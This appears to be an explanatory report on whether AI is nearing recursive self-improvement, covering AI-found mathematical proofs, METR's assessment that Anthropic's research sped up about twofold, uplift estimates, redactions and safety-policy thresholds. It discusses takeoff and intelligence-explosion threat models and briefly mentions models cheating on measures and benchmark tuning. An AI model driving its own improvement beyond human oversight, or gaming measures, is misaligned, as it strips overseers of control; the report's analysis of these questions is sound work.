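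Frequent updates can also damage a model. In Patel's September discussion, *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Charlie O'Neill of the model-training company Baseten said that a model begins to lose general abilities after hundreds of small updates, according to a Chinese summary by 张, *我们距离RSI还有多远？* ("How far are we from recursive self-improvement?"). Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which AI learns by trial and error, considers this forgetting "totally curable", but he thinks language models amount to only about a quarter of intelligence, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He and Javed have founded a company to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience, because they think the world is too complex for any simulator to prepare an agent for it.

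Toby Ord doubts that AI can invent new concepts. In *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*, he ranks proof above calculation, but ranks choosing good questions and inventing new fields above proof, and he sees very little evidence that AI can do either. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, shares some of this doubt, although he expects AI research to be automated soon. In *Automating AI Research*, written in May 2026, he counts it as weak evidence for the sceptics that AI had produced no more impressive insight in the ten years since Move 37, a startlingly original move that AlphaGo played in 2016.

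The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus predicted in 2024 that AI would improve more in mathematics than in other areas, because computers can check proofs. Beren Millidge, another participant in the September debate, thought AI might excel at every benchmark and still never cross the gap between simulation and the real world. The third participant, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, said each new model amazes people, then starts to seem dim as they use it. He expects more of these cycles than most people do, because the models still lack judgement.

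Someone can believe all this and still expect rapid change. Schulman thinks AI could surpass the best human experts at everything people do on a computer within three or four years. But Ord told Wiblin in July that AGI could easily be more than a decade away and that self-improvement probably wouldn't set off an intelligence explosion.

### Four proofs from late 2026

The mathematical problems AI solved in 2026 are a good test of whether it can have new ideas, because experts had tried and failed for decades to solve many of them.

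The most famous was the Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859. It states that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line. If so, the number of primes below any given number stays as close as possible to its expected value. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude.

Alpöge guided much of the work. In the announcement, quoted at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he says he came up with the plan to combine two ideas from a simpler problem and found the right setting for them. After that, he says, Claude "far outpaced" him. He was most struck by Claude's suggestion for the length of a chain of operations called theta lifts. The chain replaces a tool used in an older proof of a related result, because that tool has no obvious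 counterpart for whole numbers. Alpöge says he hasn't yet mastered large parts of the argument.

He released the proof as 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof against fixed logical rules. Within a day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Volunteers used two tools to confirm that the theorem was the Riemann hypothesis and not a subtly different statement, and several independently written checkers accepted the proof. But nobody can yet explain it from beginning to end, as *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) points out. The prose version is about 60,000 pages long. Alpöge first said it was 250,000 pages, but later called that figure a joke, according to *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore,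 2026).

Few people expected this so soon. A week earlier, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had expected it around 2035. In August, Anthropic had reported that Claude failed to solve the problem but raised the known minimum share of zeros on the line from 41.6 percent to 67.2 percent.

Another result concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding yes-or-no values for a set of variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables. Trying every combination takes about a thousand times longer for every ten variables added. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that every method would show this kind of exponential growth, though a better one might take a thousand times longer only for every fifty variables added, for example. OpenAI released an AI-generated refutation on 26 October, with a proof checked in Lean. Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation*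 (October 2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), and said that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm with no human input.

In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof that VP is not equal to VNP, a problem mathematicians had been trying to settle since the late 1970s. The problem concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. Both combine products of these numbers, but the determinant subtracts some products while the permanent adds them all. The determinant can be calculated quickly, but the proofs establish that calculating the permanent requires a number of additions and multiplications that grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking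 wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) reports that both proofs have versions for the proof checker Lean.

The fourth result is about multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. The school method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n^3 steps. Decades of work had lowered the exponent to about 2.37, and many researchers expected it to reach 2. OpenAI's AI found a method with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, and proved that no method can have a lower one. Outside researchers have re-proved that the faster method works, and OpenAI formalised the exponent in Lean, according to Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026).

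### How much did the AI do, and was any of it new?

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calls the proof amazing but doesn't think current AI could have found it alone. He compares it to the chess computer Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov, which used brute-force methods that didn't generalise to much else.

He may be right about how much this proof owed to Alpöge. But Claude needed no human input to find the core of the 3-SAT algorithm. OpenAI also released hundreds of other results in October, after giving a model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each (Mowshowitz, October 2026, *New Math from OpenAI*). The model solved or made progress on 372, about 9 percent. Such a low success rate matters little in mathematics if a computer can reject the failed proofs with little computation. It would matter more in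 AI research, where testing each idea might occupy thousands of chips for a week.

It is sometimes hard to establish how much humans helped. In September, an OpenAI model took 88 hours to solve another of mathematics' best-known problems, about whether the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids can break down. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* describes rumours about the proof's origins, but OpenAI denied these rumours. Two mathematicians, one of them Alpöge, had been working on a rival proof.

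It is also too early to say whether the Riemann proof contains a major new idea. In March, the mathematician Terence Tao said people prize such problems partly because they seem to need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Williams (2026) thinks the proof is still too long and rough to tell whether it has ideas that will help elsewhere. Marcus had not heard of any new techniques in it. Alpöge's account suggests that it connects existing techniques in a new way, which would be the second of the two things Tao described.

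None of this answers Ord's objection, since people had posed all four problems long before AI solved them. But Ord concedes a lot by limiting his objection to asking questions and inventing fields. As Patel replies in a later essay, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), AI has proved results of the highest difficulty without those abilities. Patel wrote on 13 November that AI had done disproportionately well at things like finding counterexamples. Ten days later came the proofs that VP is not equal to VNP, which had to rule out every possible fast method, a very different task from searching for a counterexample.

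The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should give people insight, and that the AI proofs don't. This lack of insight matters a great deal for mathematics but less for a takeoff, because an AI company can use a training method that works even if nobody understands why.

### Will the new algorithms make AI cheaper?

Neural networks spend most of their computation on multiplying matrices, so a faster method could in principle cut the cost of AI. But the exponent only describes how the number of operations grows as matrices get larger, and a method with a low exponent can still be slow at every size people use. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, n^3 is a trillion and n^2.25 is a billion, but that doesn't mean the new method would be a thousand times faster. The earlier record methods, with exponents near 2.37, were so slow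 at ordinary sizes that nobody used them. A new method would also have to suit the design of AI chips, which can multiply matrices the ordinary way extremely quickly.

The matrix result therefore doesn't by itself imply cheaper training. The other results have even less to do with the cost of AI. Training a language model doesn't involve solving 3-SAT, and the proof about the permanent rules out a fast method.

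AI has had more practical effect through ordinary engineering. Clark reports that Meta uses language models to write optimised kernels, the small programs that run operations such as matrix multiplication on its chips. Anthropic tests how much its models can speed up the code that trains a small language model. Claude Opus 4 made the code 2.9 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times faster in April 2026. A person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The test uses ordinary processors rather than AI chips, and its starting code leaves a lot of room for improvement. Companies have already heavily optimised their own training code, so they can't expect anything like a 52-fold speedup.

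### Does skill at checkable tasks carry over?

Training AI models separately on every kind of work would take an enormous amount of computation. The Oxford AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* explains that when a model learns from text, every token teaches it something. In reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, it may write thousands or even millions of tokens before it learns only whether it succeeded. An attempt of a hundred thousand tokens is roughly as long as a novel. Companies are therefore betting that practice on checkable tasks will also make models better at everything else.

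Eliezer Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at anything that people can definitely test, including improving AI itself. Williams presents both this view and the opposite one, that the ability to solve such problems may not extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and programming. AI could then prove the hardest theorems and still struggle with practical tasks such as planning a wedding.

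The history of reasoning models is evidence that skills learned in one field carry over to others. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel says that companies first developed these models on school mathematics and simple programming problems, and that the models then proved useful in many other fields. But companies have since made their models larger and trained them on many more kinds of work, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from practice at mathematics and code.

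AI's slow progress at using computers is evidence on the other side. It is easy to check whether an agent has ordered the right item from an online shop, yet in June Patel found that AI was improving at such tasks much more slowly than at programming. He thought one underrated reason was that models need to practise the same task thousands of times. A company can make a thousand copies of a software project and have a thousand agents work on them at once, but Amazon would soon block a thousand agents practising on its checkout page. If programming skill carried over easily, the lack of practice should have mattered less. But Patel also mentions other possible causes, including that models see far less high-quality material with images during training and that an hour of video takes up about a million tokens.

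Even within one kind of work, a model's skills may not carry over completely. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Patel that a model trained on short contexts may do worse when used with long ones. Patel wonders how practice at office tasks could teach a model to build a business from scratch if it doesn't even prepare the model for longer versions of the same tasks. But Amodei was talking about text length, which is a narrower issue than learning a new kind of work.

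Tests of research judgement also show mixed results. Models beat experts at choosing experiments on TasteVal but barely beat chance at comparing research proposals on TASTE. Overall, the evidence fits partial transfer, with large gains on tasks that resemble the training and smaller gains on less similar tasks.

### How much of AI research can a computer check?

AI research lies somewhere between mathematics and running a business in how easily success can be measured. Patel thinks it is close to mathematics, because a company can measure how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Researchers already judge the main phase of training this way. He also suggests other measures, such as how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar video game.

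Cindy Wu, whose objection Patel discusses in his replies to critics, thinks this skips the hardest part, which is turning a vague goal into a measure that a model can't score well on by cheating. She considers this most of the work of building AGI. Schulman's experience supports her. He says the teams that refine a model after its main training need many people to judge how it should behave in a wide range of situations.

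Patel has some evidence that AI could at least automate the work on training data. He paid for a study by Jerry Han, a Princeton student, that compared public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in the main phase of training than better designs did. Most of the improvement came from better ways to filter text and generate artificial text, which AI researchers can develop without being experts in other fields. But the study covers public datasets, and leading companies may have improved their private ones in other ways.

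Wu and Patel could both be right about different parts of the work. AI might soon take over research into making training cheaper or improving predictions, while people still have to decide what the finished model should be like. Those decisions could delay the whole process, just as human review could.

### Does a takeoff need a new method?

Patel changed his mind about takeoff between June and November because he no longer thinks AI needs to learn like a person before it can automate AI research. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was probably most of a decade away, and he now expects it by 2030. He hasn't concluded that AI can learn on the job. He still thinks models are worse than people at almost everything, and says GPT-6 couldn't replace his video editor.

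He argues that AI research depends less on deep theory than mathematics does. Mathematicians mostly value a solved problem for the understanding it brings, but an AI company would be happy with a long list of small tricks that make training more efficient. Clark similarly argues that researchers mostly take a system that works, make it larger, see what breaks and fix it. He thinks AI could do this without radical new ideas, though more slowly than if it had them. In May he estimated a more than 60 percent chance that AI could build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028.

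Learning from few examples also matters less in AI research than in most jobs, because a company can rerun a small training experiment as often as its chips allow. A political campaign, by contrast, can't rerun an election to see which speech worked. The largest experiments are the hardest to repeat, since they may need most of a company's chips for months.

Automated researchers could then look for the missing abilities themselves. Patel's June essay describes one possible way for models to learn on the job, called on-policy self-distillation. After a long session, a company trains the original model to make the same predictions as the copy that has the whole session in its context. The lessons end up in the weights, so the model no longer needs the full record. Patel also suggests that a model could build simulations of its workplace and practise in them, which he considers much more speculative.

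O'Neill worries that AI might not be able to find any breakthrough it still needs. He distinguishes research towards a measurable goal from open-ended science, where nobody can specify the goal in advance. For example, DeepMind was pursuing general intelligence through games when Alec Radford at OpenAI chose to train a model to predict the next word of ordinary text. More progress on games would not have led to that idea. If smarter AI needs another change of direction like this, and current AI can't come up with one, progress could stall even after AI has automated everything else.

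Patel gives an opposing example from his friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, who believes someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier because researchers had already identified the value of attention, its central technique. AI is good at combining known ideas from neighbouring fields. But an invention often looks like an obvious combination in hindsight, and Douglas knew which ideas to combine. Jaffe and Sherburn also found no new components in the 540 AI solutions they examined.

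A fairer test would be to train a model only on work from before 2017, the year the transformer appeared, and see whether it could invent something as good. Failure wouldn't rule out a takeoff, because AI could still make large gains by improving existing methods. People could also supply the occasional new idea, although progress would then depend on how quickly they came up with one.

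## Is AI already speeding up research at Anthropic?

AI is probably speeding up research at Anthropic a great deal, although nobody outside the company can fully check how much. The best evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November after METR spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI probably accounted for most of the extra speed.

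### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR had access to Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and looked at internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. According to a list that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic also shared its own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work and forecasts of how a future model would perform.

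METR took no payment, though it used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly to analyse data. Anthropic could turn down individual requests. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's records of their performance.

The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR dated each unreleased model by the day most Anthropic employees could first use it, to put public and private models on one timeline. It then compared how fast scores rose before and after October 2025.

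| METR's estimate | Pace since October 2025 compared with before |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| AECI, with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement from all the evidence | about 2 times |

Anthropic's models improved at 1.9 times the old rate, gaining in one year roughly what would once have taken two. METR's overall judgement covers only well-specified tasks, and METR said a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it. Most, but not all, of the METR team shared this judgement.

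METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the extra speed, a figure it called a subjective estimate. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old pace. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI.

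The interviews suggest that AI may speed up research by making experiments quicker to implement. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more of them. AI still mainly helps people do research, although staff described early signs of it working more independently in some parts of training. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

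Mowshowitz says METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. This makes it less likely that METR's expectations biased its finding.

### Evidence that outsiders can't see

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on information it could not publish.

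The redactions make some conclusions harder to check than others. Readers can see the AECI scores and draw their own trend lines. But Cotra points out that METR's reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI are missing, so readers have to take the 80 percent figure almost entirely on trust. Anthropic also removed the analysis of several bottlenecks. One Anthropic researcher told METR their favourite explanation for the acceleration, which had nothing to do with AI, but it is redacted in the published version.

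Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up research, though it was hard to tell exactly how much.

Full publication might not settle the matter either. METR says much of the unpublished evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's are very unsure how to combine it. But publication would let other specialists debate those interpretations. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to subpoena the complete version.

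### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the unredacted version, estimates that the labour uplift is now around 10. She reaches this estimate in three steps, each with its own assumption.

The first step is to work out how much of the progress comes from better algorithms rather than bigger training runs. Suppose Anthropic used to gain 10 points a year on some scale, 5 from algorithms and 5 from training compute, and now gains 20. METR found that training compute isn't growing any faster, so compute still contributes 5 and algorithms must contribute the other 15, three times as much as before. If algorithms had originally provided two thirds of the progress, they would now be improving 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses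 a range of 2 to 3 because the overall speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

In the second step, Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter about equally and combine in a Cobb-Douglas function. Multiplying labour by four then only doubles the pace of algorithmic progress, and multiplying labour by nine triples the pace. This gives a labour uplift of between 4 and 9.

The third step allows for ideas getting harder to find, which happens sooner when algorithms improve faster. In the past, hiring and growing compute made up for this. Hiring can't easily speed up to match, so AI has to add more and more labour just to hold the new pace. Cotra raises her estimate to about 10 for this reason, and says the true number could be substantially higher or lower.

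Cotra uses "an uplift of 10" to mean that researchers work as if they had ten days for every calendar day, with thinking, reading and meetings all ten times as fast. This is different from turning each researcher into a team of ten, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one.

The result depends heavily on the starting figure. The table applies the first two steps to different overall speeds, assuming that AI caused 80 percent of the extra speed and that algorithms previously provided half of all progress.

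| Overall pace of progress | Algorithmic progress with AI's help | Labour uplift required |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.5 times | 2.2 |
| 1.4 times | 1.6 times | 2.7 |
| 2 times | 2.6 times | 6.8 |
| 3 times | 4.2 times | 18 |

METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3, so its findings are compatible with an uplift of either 2 or 18, even before the third step.

The second step is also open to dispute. If chips are harder to replace with labour than Cotra assumes, the required uplift rises. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.71, close to the estimate for American manufacturing, doubling overall progress would require an uplift of about 13 instead of 6.8. With an elasticity of 0.5, no amount of labour would be enough. On the other hand, Anthropic may have moved more of its chips from other uses to experiments, which would reduce the uplift needed to explain the results. METR ruled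 out faster growth in training compute, but that doesn't rule out such a shift.

Other estimates of the uplift needed for a doubling differ widely. Kwa (2026) gets 3.5, but considers only how labour and compute combine in research, leaving out Cotra's first and third steps. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* put it at around 5. Anthropic said that month that a doubling would take about ten times its current uplift, which its staff had put at around 4, implying an uplift of about 40. If Anthropic was right, either the uplift has risen enormously since April or AI can't have caused most of a doubling. Redwood Research thought 40 was far too high, and METR's findings make that figure harder to defend.

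### Do employees know how much faster they work?

Cotra notes that her estimate of 10 is consistent with what Anthropic's staff report. In informal Slack polls in October, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. But they voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

Reported productivity gains have risen quickly. When Anthropic surveyed 16 employees about Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, the median answer was that it doubled their productivity, and answers ranged from a 30 percent gain to a 700 percent gain. In a March Slack poll of 130 people, the reported productivity multiplier for Claude Mythos Preview was about 4.

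Nobody has defined what these numbers measure. An uplift of 4 could mean that AI is as valuable to Anthropic as having every employee work four times as fast without it. It could also mean that last week's tasks would take an employee four times as long without AI, including tasks that were only worth doing because AI made them quick. Redwood Research thought an uplift of 4 in the first sense was very unlikely and guessed that the real figure for Mythos was about 1.55.

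METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier staff survey, which Anthropic used in its February risk report. METR said the sample was too small, the framing was poor and the answer options were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk at the time was very low, but thought the survey provided little evidence for that.

METR distrusts self-reports partly because of its own experiment. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), 16 experienced programmers listed real tasks from software projects they already worked on, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI (95 percent interval of 2 to 39 percent), but the programmers believed afterwards that AI had made them about 20 percent faster.

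The AI tools in this experiment are now nearly two years old, though it is sometimes used as evidence that AI doesn't help programmers. METR began a larger study in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that developers who returned from the first study finished tasks in 18 percent less time with AI (about 1.2 times as fast), and newly recruited developers in 4 percent less (about 1.04 times as fast). Neither result is statistically distinguishable from no effect.

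The true gains were probably larger, because the people and tasks that benefited most from AI tended to stay out of the study. Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk doing them without AI. One avoided submitting jobs that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. Other developers didn't join, even though METR offered $50 an hour. METR now considers this design an unreliable measure of the current speed-up and has been looking for alternatives.

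These studies don't contradict an uplift of 10 at Anthropic in October 2026, because they tested older models and different people doing different work. But they give a reason to discount employees' estimates of their own speedup. If Anthropic's staff misjudged their speed in the same proportion as the programmers of early 2025, a reported uplift of 12 would really be about 8. There is no particular reason to think the error has stayed the same size, and it could easily have grown now that people give AI whole projects they would never have attempted without it.

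METR (2026) tried to separate speed from value in a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent claimed to work 3 times as fast with AI, but to produce only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR phrased the question. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive display of some data in an hour instead of a week, but a simple chart would have been nearly as useful. METR's own employees reported smaller gains in value than any other group. They may have been more realistic because they knew about the earlier experiment, or they may have overcorrected.

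Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Two people is a tiny sample, and Anthropic's researchers have better models and far more computing power than these respondents did. But Cotra's argument depends on an increase in the value of research, and the poll questions seem to be more about speed.

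### Eight times as much code

Counting what people produce avoids some of these problems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. People disagree about how much more research this represents, though nobody thinks it is eight times as much.

Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time on code, and that AI doesn't help with the rest of the job. If code and other work combine in a Cobb-Douglas function, eight times as much code gives an uplift of √8, or about 2.8. This figure hardly changes if code is easier or harder to substitute for other work.

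| Elasticity between code and other work | Speed-up in coding implied by eight times the code | Share of time now spent coding | Overall uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17 percent | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50 percent | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83 percent | 2.91 |

In the first row, extra code helps little without more thinking and planning, so researchers spend less time coding. They could produce eight times as much code only if AI made coding extraordinarily fast, which would free many hours for other work. In the last row, extra code is very useful and researchers spend nearly all their time coding, so a more modest gain in speed is enough to produce eight times as much. The overall uplift is almost the same in both rows.

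The result depends much more on the assumption that researchers used to spend half their time coding, which Kwa chose because most people he asked found it reasonable. The uplift would be 1.9 if coding had taken up 30 percent of their time, and 4.3 if it had taken up 70 percent.

A line of code may also accomplish less than it used to. In METR's early-2025 experiment, programmers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. Kwa's central estimate is that AI makes Anthropic's code 1.83 times as long, which would make the real increase in code 4.4-fold. The uplift falls to around 2 after also allowing for AI speeding up unimportant code more than important code.

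Kwa doubts that wordiness explains most of the increase. Output per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in early 2026 and 8 times in the spring, but AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that period, and he has heard that the newer models aren't much wordier than the older ones. He worries more about code of little value. He has seen colleagues at METR redo a project's whole statistical method just to check one result, because AI made it easy. Researchers might also write more code than they need because they enjoy doing it with AI.

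His central estimate for the uplift from coding agents is about 2.5. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. Claude has checked the mathematics, but a second person has not.

That estimate is for the spring of 2026, and it is hard to get from there to Cotra's 10 by October through faster coding alone. With half of research time spent on code, Kwa's formula would require a hundred times as much code as before. The uplift could still be close to 10 if AI now also speeds up much of the other work, such as planning experiments and interpreting results. The TasteVal results make that plausible, since the best models are now more efficient than experts at choosing experiments. Otherwise the uplift is probably well below 10, and either progress has less than doubled in speed or something besides AI caused more of the speedup than METR thinks.

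### Could something else explain the rise?

One unusually large model, such as Claude Mythos Preview, could make a trend line look steeper even if research had not sped up. Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and then continued at the same rate as before. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out, because their scores keep climbing faster than the old trend. METR also thought these models made a lasting change more plausible than a one-time jump.

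A mixture of the two is harder to rule out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with several trend lines. A sudden jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate fits the scores quite well. If researchers needed ten weeks with Mythos before it affected their work, the later rate would be 1.69 times the old one. METR's finding about training compute may not rule out such a jump, since it could mean only that compute has not been growing faster over the whole period. dprkay's best guess is that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and has only recently reached 2 times.

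The apparent acceleration could also come from tuning to benchmarks, which means training models on tasks that resemble the tests. This can raise scores without making the models much more useful. A constant amount of tuning would raise the scores of old and new models alike, so to produce an acceleration, Anthropic would have to be tuning its models more than it did before October 2025. METR's lower figure of 1.4, from the analysis that includes other developers' models, might be a sign that the scores are unreliable. METR suggests that the index may have underrated Anthropic's older models, which would make the improvement since then look too large. Alternatively, it suggests that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are, so 1.4 could be too low.

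METR can't tell from the scores alone which is right. The figure of 1.4 is close to the rough estimate from TasteVal's data, which suggested that general progress across leading models had sped up by a little over a third. The assessment's other evidence could in principle reveal tuning for tests, since a model that is only good at tests wouldn't speed up anyone's research, but most of that evidence is missing from the public version.

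Anthropic has also been hiring. Two of the eleven researchers METR quotes mentioned this, and one of them called it probably the biggest factor in the speed-up. But Anthropic was already hiring before October 2025, so the earlier rate of progress reflects that. Hiring would cause an acceleration only if the research staff were growing faster than before or the new hires were unusually good. dprkay guesses that the number of capabilities researchers grows 1.5- to 2-fold a year. If labour and experiment compute count equally, as Cotra assumes, even a sudden doubling of staff would speed up algorithmic progress by only about 40 percent.

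The choice of trend line may matter more than any of these. Anthropic progressed fairly slowly for a while before late 2025, which lowers the rate that METR uses for comparison. For example, if a company gains 12 points in a year, 4 in the next six months, and 20 in the year after that, its last year is 1.9 times as fast as the average of the previous eighteen months, but only 1.7 times as fast as the first year.

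METR's 95 percent interval reflects the uncertainty in each model's score, but not the choice of which models to include or what to assume about the difficulty of the tests. Different assumptions about difficulty give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR says most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

Nearly all of these objections are compatible with some acceleration, since even the unfavourable trend lines mostly give figures well above 1. The evidence for a doubling is much weaker. Someone who trusted only the public data might reasonably estimate about 1.5, and would need to rely on METR's judgement of the hidden evidence to go higher.

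### A safety threshold and a stock-market filing

The difference between 1.7 and 2 matters to Anthropic because its safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling. In its public risk report in August, the company acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a doubling. Brinsa reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but the company still considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR used one of the private report's leading indicators to calculate that progress had sped up 1.97 times, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

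METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the policy's early-warning threshold.

By November Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Its amended prospectus, which tells investors about the business and its risks, said that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November Anthropic published a safety document saying that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. The next day, a second amendment to the prospectus said that Anthropic had met it (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*).

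The two statements are compatible because the policy counts progress Anthropic expects as well as progress it has observed. According to the second amendment, the decision rests on future models and the overall rate of progress, not on current models. METR had tested Mythos 5.2 in September and considered it a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research (METR, 2026). The unreleased models in METR's assessment also include an early version of Mythos 5.2.

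METR's finding of a doubling doesn't by itself mean that Anthropic has crossed the threshold in its own policy. The policy's baseline is the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much, while METR used the average from March 2024 to October 2025, which includes the slow stretch. If Anthropic had an earlier period of faster progress, the increase would be smaller by the policy's measure. Based on the assessment and the policy, Cotra nevertheless thought that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, several days before the company said so.

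The filing is weak evidence about the actual pace of research, because a share sale gives Anthropic other reasons to mention the threshold. Investors might pay more for a company whose product is speeding up its own research, especially if they think competitors will fall behind. Companies can also face lawsuits if a prospectus leaves out a serious risk, which is a reason to mention the threshold as soon as it seems close, though announcing it may invite regulators to intervene. METR's judgement deserves more weight, although METR also has some reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic, which decides how much METR gets to see.

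### What the assessment implies for a takeoff

In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026) takes METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will automate AI research sooner than he had expected, but only moderate evidence that an intelligence explosion would follow. If AI is already speeding up research much more than he realised, and its contribution is also growing faster, then full automation is closer.

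For the second, he divides the feedback loop into three stages and asks what METR's findings imply about each. The first stage is how much extra research labour a company gets when its AI improves. Anthropic's models advanced by about two years' worth of progress at the old rate, and the useful labour they supplied seems to have grown far more than he would have predicted from that, so he now thinks this stage is much stronger than he used to.

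The second stage is how much that labour helps when experiments also need chips. The pace of progress roughly doubled while training compute kept growing at its old rate, which counts against the extreme view that extra labour is nearly useless without extra compute. This evidence doesn't count against the more moderate view that a shortage of chips would cap the speed-up at several times today's pace, because Anthropic is still far below that cap. It also doesn't show whether algorithms would keep improving if training runs stopped getting larger. Davidson has changed his mind only slightly about this stage.

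The third stage is how much progress a given amount of research effort produces. If some of the acceleration in late 2025 came from research becoming easier, the returns to effort are a bit higher than he had thought. Doubting AI's contribution is therefore only a limited reason to be sceptical of a takeoff. A sceptic who accepts that progress has doubled, but thinks AI provided little of the extra labour, has to explain why the same effort now achieves so much more. The main alternative is to show that hiring or the supply of chips for experiments also sped up.

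Davidson thinks the feedback loop could still be too weak to keep progress accelerating once AI does all the research. Even if it is, he expects full automation to make progress much faster than it is today.

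## What do OpenAI's and Google's own records of daily research show?

OpenAI and Google have published data on how much AI helps with their own research. The figures come from everyday work, where instructions are often vague and nobody has prepared the task for an AI. OpenAI's researchers now rely heavily on agents, but in October, without human intervention, the agents finished fewer than half of the tasks that would take a person two to eight hours. Google found no significant acceleration of its research overall.

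### More agents and more code

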